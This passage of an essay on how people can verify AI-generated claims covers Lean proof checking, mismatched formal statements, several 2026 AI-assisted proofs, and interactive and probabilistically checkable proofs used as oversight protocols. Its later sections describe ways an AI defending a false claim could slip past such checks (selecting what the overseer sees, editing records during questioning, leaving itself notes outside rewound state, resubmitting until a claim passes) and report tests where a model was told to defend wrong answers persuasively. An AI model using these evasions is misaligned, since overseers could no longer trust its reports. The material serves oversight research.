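Burge contrasted the four colour program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, other people have good reason to believe her next claim. But this is the same kind of reason Omar had for believing the AI about 8,051, and Burge did not think it gave those people the knowledge that Appel and Haken had.

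Duede and Davey treat neural networks like the genius. They imagine a network that has learned from examples to recognise the cases for which four colours are enough, and that has never made a mistake. If it approves all 1,834 cases, mathematicians have strong grounds for believing the theorem, but nobody knows what procedure the network followed, so it hasn't done their reasoning for them. If it rejects a case and someone confirms by hand that the case is a counterexample, that person knows the theorem is false.

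They also describe a real search in which a language model wrote programs to build "cap sets". In the version they discuss, each point has eight coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2, and no three points may add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The search found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. For any two points, only one third point could break the rule, so checking the set means looking up one point for each of the 130,816 pairs. A short program can do this, and nobody needs to know how the language model works.

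Duede and Davey's main proposal extends this to proofs. Suppose a language model writes a proof in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a standard rule. The proof is far too long to read, so people give it to a simple checking program that they understand. At any point they could in principle say what the program is doing, such as confirming that line 15,435 follows from two earlier lines. If the program finds no errors, Duede and Davey hold that people know the theorem on purely rational grounds, even though nobody can read the proof or explain how the model found it. If the model only reports that it has a proof, people can rely only on the model's record.

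We can test this proposal on the genius. Suppose she has answered 1,000 questions, all correctly. Someone who averages three mistakes per 1,000 answers would have about a 5% chance of the same perfect record, and the record is weak evidence about new kinds of questions. Now suppose she writes her next answer as a formal proof, and the checker accepts it. Her record no longer matters, because a working checker accepts valid proofs and rejects faulty ones regardless of who wrote them.

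People have more than the checker's track record to rely on, because they also know why it works. It applies the same few rules to every subject, so it does nothing new when it checks a proof about an unfamiliar one.

Duede and Davey assume a checker that is transparent "to us", but most people who use one have never read its code. Yu and Jia (2025) point out in *Truth Without Comprehension* that the software runs to tens of thousands of lines, more than mathematicians can realistically audit. So although an overseer isn't relying on the AI that wrote the proof, she is usually relying on the people who wrote and tested the checker, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on each other.

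### What Lean checks

Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, a proof assistant and programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with a one-line theorem named "one_plus_one". Its statement is 1 + 1 = 2, and its proof is the instruction "rfl", which tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they match. Longer proofs draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

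Lean turns a proof into elementary steps, however the proof was found, and a small part of the software called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If the kernel works, mistakes by the AI or in the tools that help people write proofs can't get a faulty proof past it.

Lean would have helped the overseer who had only a minute to find out whether 8,053 is prime. The AI could write the claim in Lean with a proof that carries out the 24 divisions, and she could run the proof almost at once.

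The kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any other assumptions in the code. In pure mathematics, this covers nearly everything that needs checking, because the axioms are few and widely accepted. It would cover much less of the argument that a company underpaid its employee. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the four premises, but the overseer would still need a lawyer to say whether the job was exempt.

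In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof that an AI has written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without an error?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

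Software can do most of the checking for the last three. For the third, a separate program can compare the theorem the code proves with the theorem someone asked for, and check which axioms the proof uses. This would reveal whether the author had changed a key definition, added the conclusion as an axiom, or left a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

For the fourth, people can run the same proof through several kernels. Lean's developers (2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone may submit another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the others.

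Yu and Jia worry that every checker needs another checker. In the early 2010s, a bug in the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant, briefly let people certify false theorems. In 1994, a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip produced wrong results in arithmetic. Even a correct program can go wrong if someone has tampered with the software that translates it for the machine. Yu and Jia are right that some trust is always needed. But for a false proof to pass five kernels written by different programmers and run on different computers, all five would have to fail on that proof. A random hardware fault is also more likely to make a good proof fail than to make a bad one pass.

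None of this helps an overseer who has only heard that Lean accepted the proof. If she heard it from the AI, she is still taking the AI's word. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses OpenAI's proof of a theorem he had long hoped to return to. He presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization, after all". That was a sensible guess from an expert who hadn't had time to look, but he had not yet verified anything. According to Torres, Buzzard noted on 12 November that many of the results OpenAI released in October had still not gone through all his tests.

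### When the formal statement is not what anyone meant

Buzzard's first question is the hardest to hand over to a machine. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof reduces the human job to "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant".

Familiar symbols can make this harder than it sounds. In Lean, 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because −2 is not a natural number. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Lean has these conventions because every operation must have a result for every input, and people who know about them can easily work around them.

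Suppose a company asks an AI to prove in Lean that its payment software never lets customers overspend. The AI represents balances as natural numbers, defines the new balance as the old balance minus the payment, and proves that the new balance is never below zero. Lean's kernel accepts the proof, and the theorem is true. But a customer with £3 can still buy something for £5, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5. The overseer should have asked for a proof that the software refuses any payment larger than the balance.

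Division can cause similar trouble. Suppose the theorem is that there is a test plan on which a program's failure rate, defined as failures divided by tests, is at most 1%. A plan with no tests has a failure rate of 0 divided by 0, which Lean evaluates to 0, so the empty plan is enough to prove the theorem.

The conventions can also make a true claim false. Subtracting 5 from a number and then adding 5 normally gives the original number, but with Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 + 5 is 5.

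A wrong definition can make an entire proof irrelevant. In May 2025 González announced on a Lean forum, in *MENTA v6* (2025), that he had formalised an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers. Five minutes later another user quoted a line of the code labelled as a stub, or stand-in, for the zeta function. If a stand-in had no zeros, Lean would accept a proof that all its zeros lie in any chosen place, and mathematicians would learn nothing about the real function.

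Proofs about software have the same weakness. Lean's developers describe how an AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. That theorem covers files the program compressed itself, but not a malicious file from elsewhere. jmason.ie (2026) describes a search for bugs in verified compression software written in Lean, which found two that the proofs didn't cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the specification had not ruled out, and the other was in the C++ software that Lean programs run on.

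The formal proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside its paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* commented that this "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". That is true of the formal statement, if it correctly expresses the intended result. But according to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader who hears that Lean has checked "the proof" could easily think that it has checked the steps in the paper.

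With a good library, checking the statement can still be quick. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz refused to read a 12-page argument by an AI and asked for it in Lean. Four hours later, the mathematician received a 1,076-line file. The mathematician first made sure that the code would not delete anything, since Lean programs can do that, then checked that the theorem asserted the existence of a counterexample, that its statement used only concepts from Mathlib, and that the proof compiled. All this took less than five minutes.

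### What people checked in four results from 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with help from the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind undoes the first.

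Alpöge needed only one map to refute this. Anyone can work out its determinant and then confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means no map can undo it. Terence Tao noted in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for the check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean. Checking the counterexample is much like checking Ruth's multiplication, with ordinary algebra in place of arithmetic.

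The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was harder to check. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to make every condition in a list of short conditions true. It held that the worst-case time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI proved that a faster method exists. Running the method on examples was not enough to confirm this, because the claim is about puzzles of every size. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Experts could then check the result by reading those proofs, without relying on Lean.

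In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had read and understood the proof, which also had a Lean certificate. The result would therefore still have support if Lean had a bug or if one of the readers missed an error.

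Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude and released on 20 November, had no such readers. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. People could still answer each of Buzzard's four questions.

They could compare the statement with one that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it, before anyone had a proof. The comparison is useful because neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording in Mathlib. The statement is short enough to read: if zeta is 0 at some number other than 1 or a negative even integer, then that number's real part is ½. It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean has to give it one. According to Torres, two separate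 tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved this same statement.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he found the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran other checkers. One took about 28 minutes and another about three minutes. A third reached its computing limit on five files, then accepted them when he raised the limit. Sutherland also tested whether he could use the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of the definitions, because a stand-in for the zeta function would probably not have led to the right equivalents.

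The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that they ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

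Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. But the formal statement could also be wrong, and even a checker without bugs would miss that. People had examined the statement in this case, so such an error is unlikely too. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, raised the same point before the certification, when he was already 98 or 99% certain of the result. He warned that one has to be careful that Lean "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving", according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

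An overseer who runs these checks has verified the Riemann hypothesis in the working sense, even if she knows very little number theory, because a faulty proof would very probably have failed them. She relies on Mathlib's definitions and on the people who wrote the kernels, but her grounds for accepting the result don't depend on the word of Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

Readers had only Alpöge's word, however, for the announcement's claim that his work with the AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said it was a joke.

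### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than the assurance that a theorem is true. Efim Zelmanov, in Bayer and colleagues' collection, says that the purpose of a proof is understanding. He writes that if a computer approved a proof in which he saw no big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as though the computer hadn't approved it.

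Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, discusses Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about a machine that instantly and correctly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop writing them. Rav thought they would lose a great deal by stopping, because proofs also contain methods and connections that people use elsewhere. This is why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know. Enayat also takes up Wittgenstein's idea that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can recognise and reproduce it, even if it is long and difficult. Enayat expects machine-certified proofs to become abundant while human understanding falls behind.

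Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, asks whether a checker's verdict gives people any more reason for belief than a child gets from "Because I told you so". The comparison is fair as a complaint about understanding, since the verdict explains nothing, but it is much weaker as an argument about belief. A parent can give that answer even when there is no good reason behind it, whereas a working checker rejects bad proofs, and anyone who doubts its verdict can run a different checker.

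Reading a proof with understanding doesn't guarantee that it is right either. Bayer and colleagues describe a theorem in dynamical systems that Noel Baker published in 1970. Experts accepted the proof for about half a century, and some adapted its method for their own papers. Then Lasse Rempe-Gillen showed that it depended on a false statement and that nobody could repair it along the original lines. In the same collection, Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

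Even a result that is easy to check can be hard to explain. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains why certain combinations of variables appear in Alpöge's counterexample, but not why they have those coefficients. Ruth's multiplication likewise doesn't show how anyone might have found the factors of 8,051. Someone who sees that 8,051 is 90 squared minus 7 squared can use the same method on other numbers, but she has no stronger grounds than Ruth for believing that the factors are correct.

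An overseer who only has to accept or reject a theorem doesn't need an explanation. She may need one to tell whether the formal statement is right, because people who know a subject well are more likely to notice a strange definition. She will also need one to find out what would happen under slightly different assumptions, which the kernel hasn't checked.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work, as separate evidence of understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee justifies this by saying that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video may reveal that an author doesn't understand a correct proof. It is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct, since someone can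 explain a flawed proof clearly and confidently.

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad's objection is about what mathematicians owe each other, and it would apply even if every line of the proof were correct.

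## Can a few checks verify a claim whose full argument is too long to read?

Lean's kernel could check all 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis because a computer can quickly apply the same fixed rules to every line. Many other arguments have steps that may need a person's judgement, or may have too many steps even for a computer, so an overseer can check only some of them. She may learn little from checking 190 of 200 steps if the mistake is in the other ten. But since the 1970s, computer scientists have designed checks that a false claim would probably fail wherever the mistake is.

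### A prover that the verifier need not trust

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, contrasted proofs that someone can write down in a book with proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where the listeners can ask questions. They defined a mathematical version of the classroom, called an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with much less power asks questions, partly at random, before accepting or rejecting it. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

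- If the claim is true, an honest prover can almost always get the verifier to accept it.
- If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small probability.

Computer scientists call the second property soundness, but that word already has another meaning for arguments, so "false-acceptance limit" is a less confusing name. It is the highest probability with which a procedure accepts a false claim. The limit holds for every possible prover, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the prover works or whether it is honest. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier only has to trust its own coin tosses.

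The survey article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives an everyday example. You claim that an expensive wine tastes different from a cheap one, and your spouse doubts it. Your spouse secretly picks one of the two, pours you a glass and asks which it is. If you can't taste a difference, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is less than 1 in 1,000.

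Goldwasser and colleagues used the same idea for a claim about numbers. Suppose the prover claims that no whole number's square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks a random number from 1 to 6.
2. If the coin came up heads, she squares her number, divides by 7 and sends the prover the remainder. If it came up tails, she multiplies the square by 3 before dividing.
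3. The prover says which way the coin fell.

The claim is true, and the prover can always answer correctly, because heads gives a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 and tails gives 3, 5 or 6. Suppose the prover instead makes the same claim about 2, which is false because 3 squared is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. The verifier now multiplies by 2 after tails, so heads and tails each give 1, 2 and 4 equally often. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can then only guess, and it would guess correctly in all ten rounds about once in 1,024 attempts.

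With numbers this small, the verifier could try all the squares. But for very large numbers, no efficient method was known in 1985 without knowing the prime factors of the divisor. The verifier can still run each round easily, because she only has to multiply and divide.

### One wrong total among a million

Some random checks don't need the prover to answer any questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a check for matrix multiplication that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a table of numbers, and people multiply matrices when they combine a table of quantities with a table of prices.

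Suppose a restaurant has two orders, one for 1 plate and 2 bowls and the other for 3 plates and 4 bowls. North, a supplier, charges £5 for a plate and £7 for a bowl. Another supplier, South, charges £6 and £8. An AI works out what each order would cost:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| First order | £19 | £22 |
| Second order | £43 | £51 |

The last total should be £50. The overseer can look for errors without working out any of the four totals separately:

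1. She tosses a coin for each supplier to decide whether to include it. Suppose she includes both.
2. She adds the included suppliers' prices for each item, which gives £11 for a plate and £15 for a bowl.
3. She works out each order at these combined prices. The first comes to £41 and the second to £93.
4. She adds the AI's totals for the included suppliers, which gives £41 for the first order and £94 for the second.
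5. She compares the results. Since £93 is not £94, at least one of the AI's totals is wrong.

In mathematical notation, the AI claims that *AB* = *C*. The overseer picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones and checks whether *A*(*Bt*) = *Ct*.

In this example, she catches the error whenever she includes South, which is half the time. Two errors could cancel out, for instance if the AI had also made the second order £1 too cheap at North. But whatever she has decided about the other suppliers, including South changes the difference between the two sums by £1, so the sums can't match both with South and without it. The same reasoning applies to any wrong table, so each check has at least a 50% chance of catching it.

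For big tables, checking the totals takes much less work than calculating them. With 1,000 orders, 1,000 products and 1,000 suppliers, the AI has to calculate a million totals, which takes a billion multiplications. One of Freivalds's checks takes about a million multiplications and some addition. If a single total were wrong, that check would have one chance in two of finding the error, compared with one in a million if the overseer recalculated one total at random. Five checks would miss the error at most one time in 32.

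### When the overseer makes mistakes

In the classical theory the verifier is an algorithm that never slips, but a person may misread a record or add wrongly. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with two numbers:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check which the person carries out correctly. It is ½ for Freivalds's check.
- *c* is the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly, whatever the AI has told her.

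A false claim fails if she carries out the check correctly and the check exposes it, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The claim therefore passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If she carries out 90% of Freivalds's checks correctly, this bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a false claim always passes when she makes a mistake.

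The overseer starts with an evidence score of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, she multiplies the score by the inverse of the bound, here 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.82. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-acceptance limit she chose in advance. She rejects it if it fails a check or if she runs out of time first. The multiplier works like a likelihood ratio, but it comes from the design of the check and a bound on her own mistakes.

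If she chooses a limit of 5%, the score has to reach 20. Five passes bring it only to 19.9, so she needs a sixth. If she never made mistakes, each pass would double the score and five would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds however the AI answers. Their proof treats the score like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets everything he has each time. A win multiplies his money by 1.82, but his chance of winning is at most 0.55, so on average he doesn't gain anything. His chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise his average would be more than the £1 he started with.

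An AI defending a false claim is in the gambler's position. It can adapt its answers to everything said so far, but the overseer makes a new random choice each round, so the AI's chance of passing the next check never exceeds the bound. The overseer can accept as soon as the score reaches 20, without deciding the number of checks in advance.

Each extra check makes it less likely that she accepts a false claim, but more likely that she rejects a true one by mistake. If she gets 90% of checks right and the AI always answers well, a true claim has at least a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of surviving six checks. The chance may be higher, since some of her mistakes may not make the claim fail. An overseer who got 98% of checks right would need only five checks and would accept a true claim at least 90% of the time.

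Several small checks can still work better than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a product of 20-by-20 matrices. They assume that someone who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer about 94% of the time, which leaves a false-acceptance limit of 6.2%. Five of Freivalds's checks lower the limit to 3.3%. But the researchers chose these figures to illustrate the theory and did not measure them. If direct multiplication takes half the mental effort they assume, its limit falls to 3.4% and both methods meet a 5% target.

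### A conference schedule with one conflict

Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser who asks an AI for a conference schedule, which the AI claims has no conflicts. The organiser can break this claim into a list of requirements, such as that a room is free for a particular session, or that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The schedule breaks the requirement about speakers if Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45.

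Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one. The organiser draws a requirement at random, checks it against the records, puts it back and draws again. Each draw has only a 2% chance of finding the conflict, so a pass multiplies her evidence that the schedule meets every requirement by 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. She needs 149 draws to bring the chance of missing the conflict every time down to 5%. If she recognises the conflict only 90% of the times she draws it, she needs 165.

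She would do better to check all 50 requirements, which settles the question if she makes no mistakes. Even if she gets only 90% of the checks right, going through the list twice would miss the conflict 1% of the time, provided her mistakes are unrelated. Sampling without repeats hardly helps, because she would have to check 48 of the 50 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding the one the schedule breaks.

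Most organisers would rather follow up what looks suspicious than draw requirements at random. Zhang and colleagues let them mix the two, but count only the chance of a random draw as evidence, because a hunch isn't guaranteed to find a conflict. In their example, a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser gets 90% of checks right. She needs 332 passes if she always draws at random, and 1,663 if she does so in only a fifth of the rounds.

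Random sampling does badly here because only one requirement in 50 reveals the conflict. Freivalds's check needs only five or six passes because a wrong total fails half of the possible checks.

### Simulations in which no people took part

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model, the prover, defended an answer and another, the verifier, questioned it. The prover was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They were tested on 198 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond. Among cases where the prover never changed its answer, the verifier accepted 67% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. Acceptance was therefore useful evidence, since the verifier was about 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

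The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The verifier accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. That difference may be due to chance, but either way the verifier's approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims, and so questioned only the parts it partly understood. When GPT-5.5 was the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro the verifier, Gemini accepted 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

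They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, and Haiku accepted 6% of these answers. When they added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

These results don't test the theorem, because the verifier chose its own questions, did not have to run any particular check and kept no evidence score. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies the same method, notes that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. The simulations also provide no information about *c* for human overseers, which nobody has measured for such checks.

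### Spreading one error through a whole proof

Like the schedule, a proof can have a single error that a random check would almost certainly miss. Familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, for example, have a mistake in only one line. But computer scientists can rewrite a proof so that one mistake shows up almost everywhere. They call the result a probabilistically checkable proof.

Suppose 1,001 people sit in a circle, and an AI claims to have given each of them a red or blue hat so that no neighbours match. This is impossible, because the colours would have to alternate and 1,001 is odd. But the AI can arrange the hats so that only one pair of neighbours matches. An overseer who checked one random pair of neighbours would have one chance in 1,001 of finding it.

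Now suppose the AI has to supply a much longer table instead of a list of hats. The table has an entry for every possible group of people, which states whether the group has an odd or an even number of red hats. The overseer uses it like this:

1. She tosses a coin for each pair of neighbours to decide whether to select it.
2. Each selected pair should have exactly one red hat. If she has selected an odd number of pairs, the red hats should therefore add up to an odd number, and if she has selected an even number of pairs, to an even number.
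3. Someone who belongs to two selected pairs counts twice, which doesn't affect whether the sum is odd or even. So she only needs the entry for the group of people who belong to exactly one selected pair.

If the table describes the AI's actual hats, this entry is wrong whenever she has selected the matching pair, which is half the time. The single mistake therefore affects half of her possible questions, much as one wrong total did in Freivalds's check.

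The AI could cheat by writing the answers she hopes to see, without basing them on any arrangement of hats. To guard against this, she also looks up two random groups and the group of people who belong to exactly one of them. If the first two entries are both "odd," for example, the third must be "even." A table that is far from describing any real arrangement will often fail this test. The AI might still falsify a few entries that she is likely to need, so she never directly looks up the group she wants. Instead, she combines it with a random group, looks up the result and the random group, and works out the answer from those two entries.

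This table would have 2 to the power 1,001 entries, far too many to write down. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that more compact formats exist for every formal proof. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, imagines a mathematician with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is several thousand pages long. A computer could rewrite the proof without making it much longer, and a reader could then check it by looking at as few as three randomly chosen bits (zeros or ones). If she looked at 300 bits, she would accept an incorrect proof with a probability of only 2 to the power −100. Quanta Magazine (2022) quotes the computer scientist Swastik Kopparty on how surprising this was: "It was inconceivable that such a thing was true."

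Two requirements limit the method's use in oversight. As Arora notes, the original proof must be in a formal language, so it can't be an ordinary argument in English. The rewritten proof must also stay fixed while the reader checks it, because an AI that made up each entry on request could fit its answers to the reader's earlier questions.

### Arguments that depend on human judgement

Formal proofs don't cover much of what overseers have to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long AI-written legal contract, where only a person can judge whether each passage is right. They look for ways to check such work with a single AI and few human judgements, instead of having a second AI argue against the first.

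No method can verify the result of every task with only a few checks. If a result depends on every judgement being right, the overseer has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study robust tasks, where the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. To get a false result past the overseer, the AI would have to misreport more than that fraction, and random checks would soon find one of the misreported judgements.

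Suppose an AI reports that most of a company's 10,000 customer complaints are about late deliveries, and this would still be true if any 10% of the complaints were misclassified. The report can then be false only if the AI misclassified more than 1,000 complaints. If the overseer reads 29 complaints at random and accepts the report only if the AI classified them all correctly, a false report has less than a 5% chance of passing. She would still need to read only 29 if there were ten million complaints.

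The contract is harder, because one bad clause can ruin it. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, which makes tasks more robust to occasional human error but doesn't protect against an AI that misreports the answers. If three people judge each of 1,000 clauses, the AI can hide a bad clause by changing only two of the 3,000 answers. Checking a claim that every clause is acceptable is therefore much like checking the conference schedule.

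### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues take advantage of the fact that an AI is a program, which the people who run it can stop and restore. Their method, which they call a rewindable interactive proof, works roughly as follows:

1. The AI works out its full argument in a special format, like the table of hats, but doesn't send it.
2. The verifier saves a copy of the AI's state at that moment.
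3. She asks for one entry of the argument and notes the answer.
4. She restores the saved state, so that the AI has no memory of the question, and asks for another entry.

The AI answers each question as if it were the first, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. This constrains it as much as writing down the whole argument in advance would. A detective can't impose the same constraint on a suspect, because the suspect remembers the earlier questions.

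The method works for robust tasks. It doesn't assume that any AI is honest, and unlike many systems for checking computations, it doesn't rely on cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding cryptography an advantage now that AI systems are casting doubt on the assumptions behind it.

They tested it on a simple task, in which a program decides which digit an image shows by taking a majority vote over many small samples of its pixels. An image classifier took the place of the human judge and voted on each sample. The largest version needed about 67 million votes, but the verifier had to check only about 80 of them to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. So few checks were enough because roughly 30% of the votes would have had to change to alter the result.

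The researchers point out that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without the AI by taking a similar number of samples herself. They also chose images for which the vote was not close. The method would be more useful for tasks where later questions depend on earlier answers, but they did not test such tasks.

Rewinding fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, an AI agent that could write to a file on another computer might leave itself a note about the verifier's earlier questions. The verifier also has to control the machine that runs the AI, which a developer usually does but a customer does not. A customer could open a new conversation for each question, but she would have to trust the company not to share memory between conversations.

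### What the guarantees depend on

The overseer has to choose the questions herself or draw them at random. If the AI chose which requirements of the schedule to show the organiser, it could show her only the 49 that hold. Asking the AI to pick at random has the same problem, because she would have only its word that the choice was random.

The records must also stay fixed once questioning begins. If the AI could edit the schedule after hearing a question about Lee, it could move the panel and later move it back. The AI must not know the check in advance either. In the restaurant example, if it knew the overseer would include both suppliers, it could make one total £1 too high and the other £1 too low. The errors would cancel, and the table would pass.

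The claim must also be definitely true or false. "No speaker has two sessions at once" qualifies, but "the programme is interesting" doesn't, so no number of checks could limit how often she wrongly accepts it. Zhang and colleagues add that a schedule may match its records perfectly even when the records are wrong.

The bound on human mistakes is the hardest part to justify. It has to hold even against an AI that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse. An overseer who got 90% of checks right in training, with an AI that was trying to help, may do much worse with one that isn't.

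The limit also covers only one review of one claim. If an AI submits 20 false claims and each has a 5% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that the overseer accepts at least one. The risk also grows if an AI can revise a rejected answer and resubmit it until it passes, and Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't limit the error across those attempts. An overseer who expects many attempts therefore needs a much lower limit for each. With Freivalds's check this takes little extra work, since ten more passes lower the limit about a thousandfold if she makes no mistakes.

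### Has she verified an argument that she never followed?

An overseer who accepts the restaurant's table after it passes five of Freivalds's checks has verified it in the working sense. She relies on the prices, the quantities, her coin tosses and her own arithmetic, and a wrong table would probably have failed. She doesn't need to know how the AI worked out the totals, just as Ruth didn't need to know how it had found 83 and 97.

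The overseer knows only that the table is probably right, but other kinds of checking leave some doubt too. Ruth could have made a slip in her multiplication, and people miss errors even when they read an entire proof. The overseer can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes by running more checks, as long as she carries them out reliably.

She still needs a reason to believe that the checks work. For Freivalds's check, she can follow the reason herself, since a wrong answer can't make the two sums equal both with South included and with South left out. The known proofs of the PCP theorem are much harder, so most people would have to trust mathematicians that it is true. That is a kind of deference, but not to the AI whose claim she is checking.

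She has verified the claim or, with a probabilistically checkable proof, that a correct proof of it exists, but she can't repeat the argument or say why the claim is true. Some interactive proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, are designed so that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes such a proof as giving highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, but no other information about that proof.

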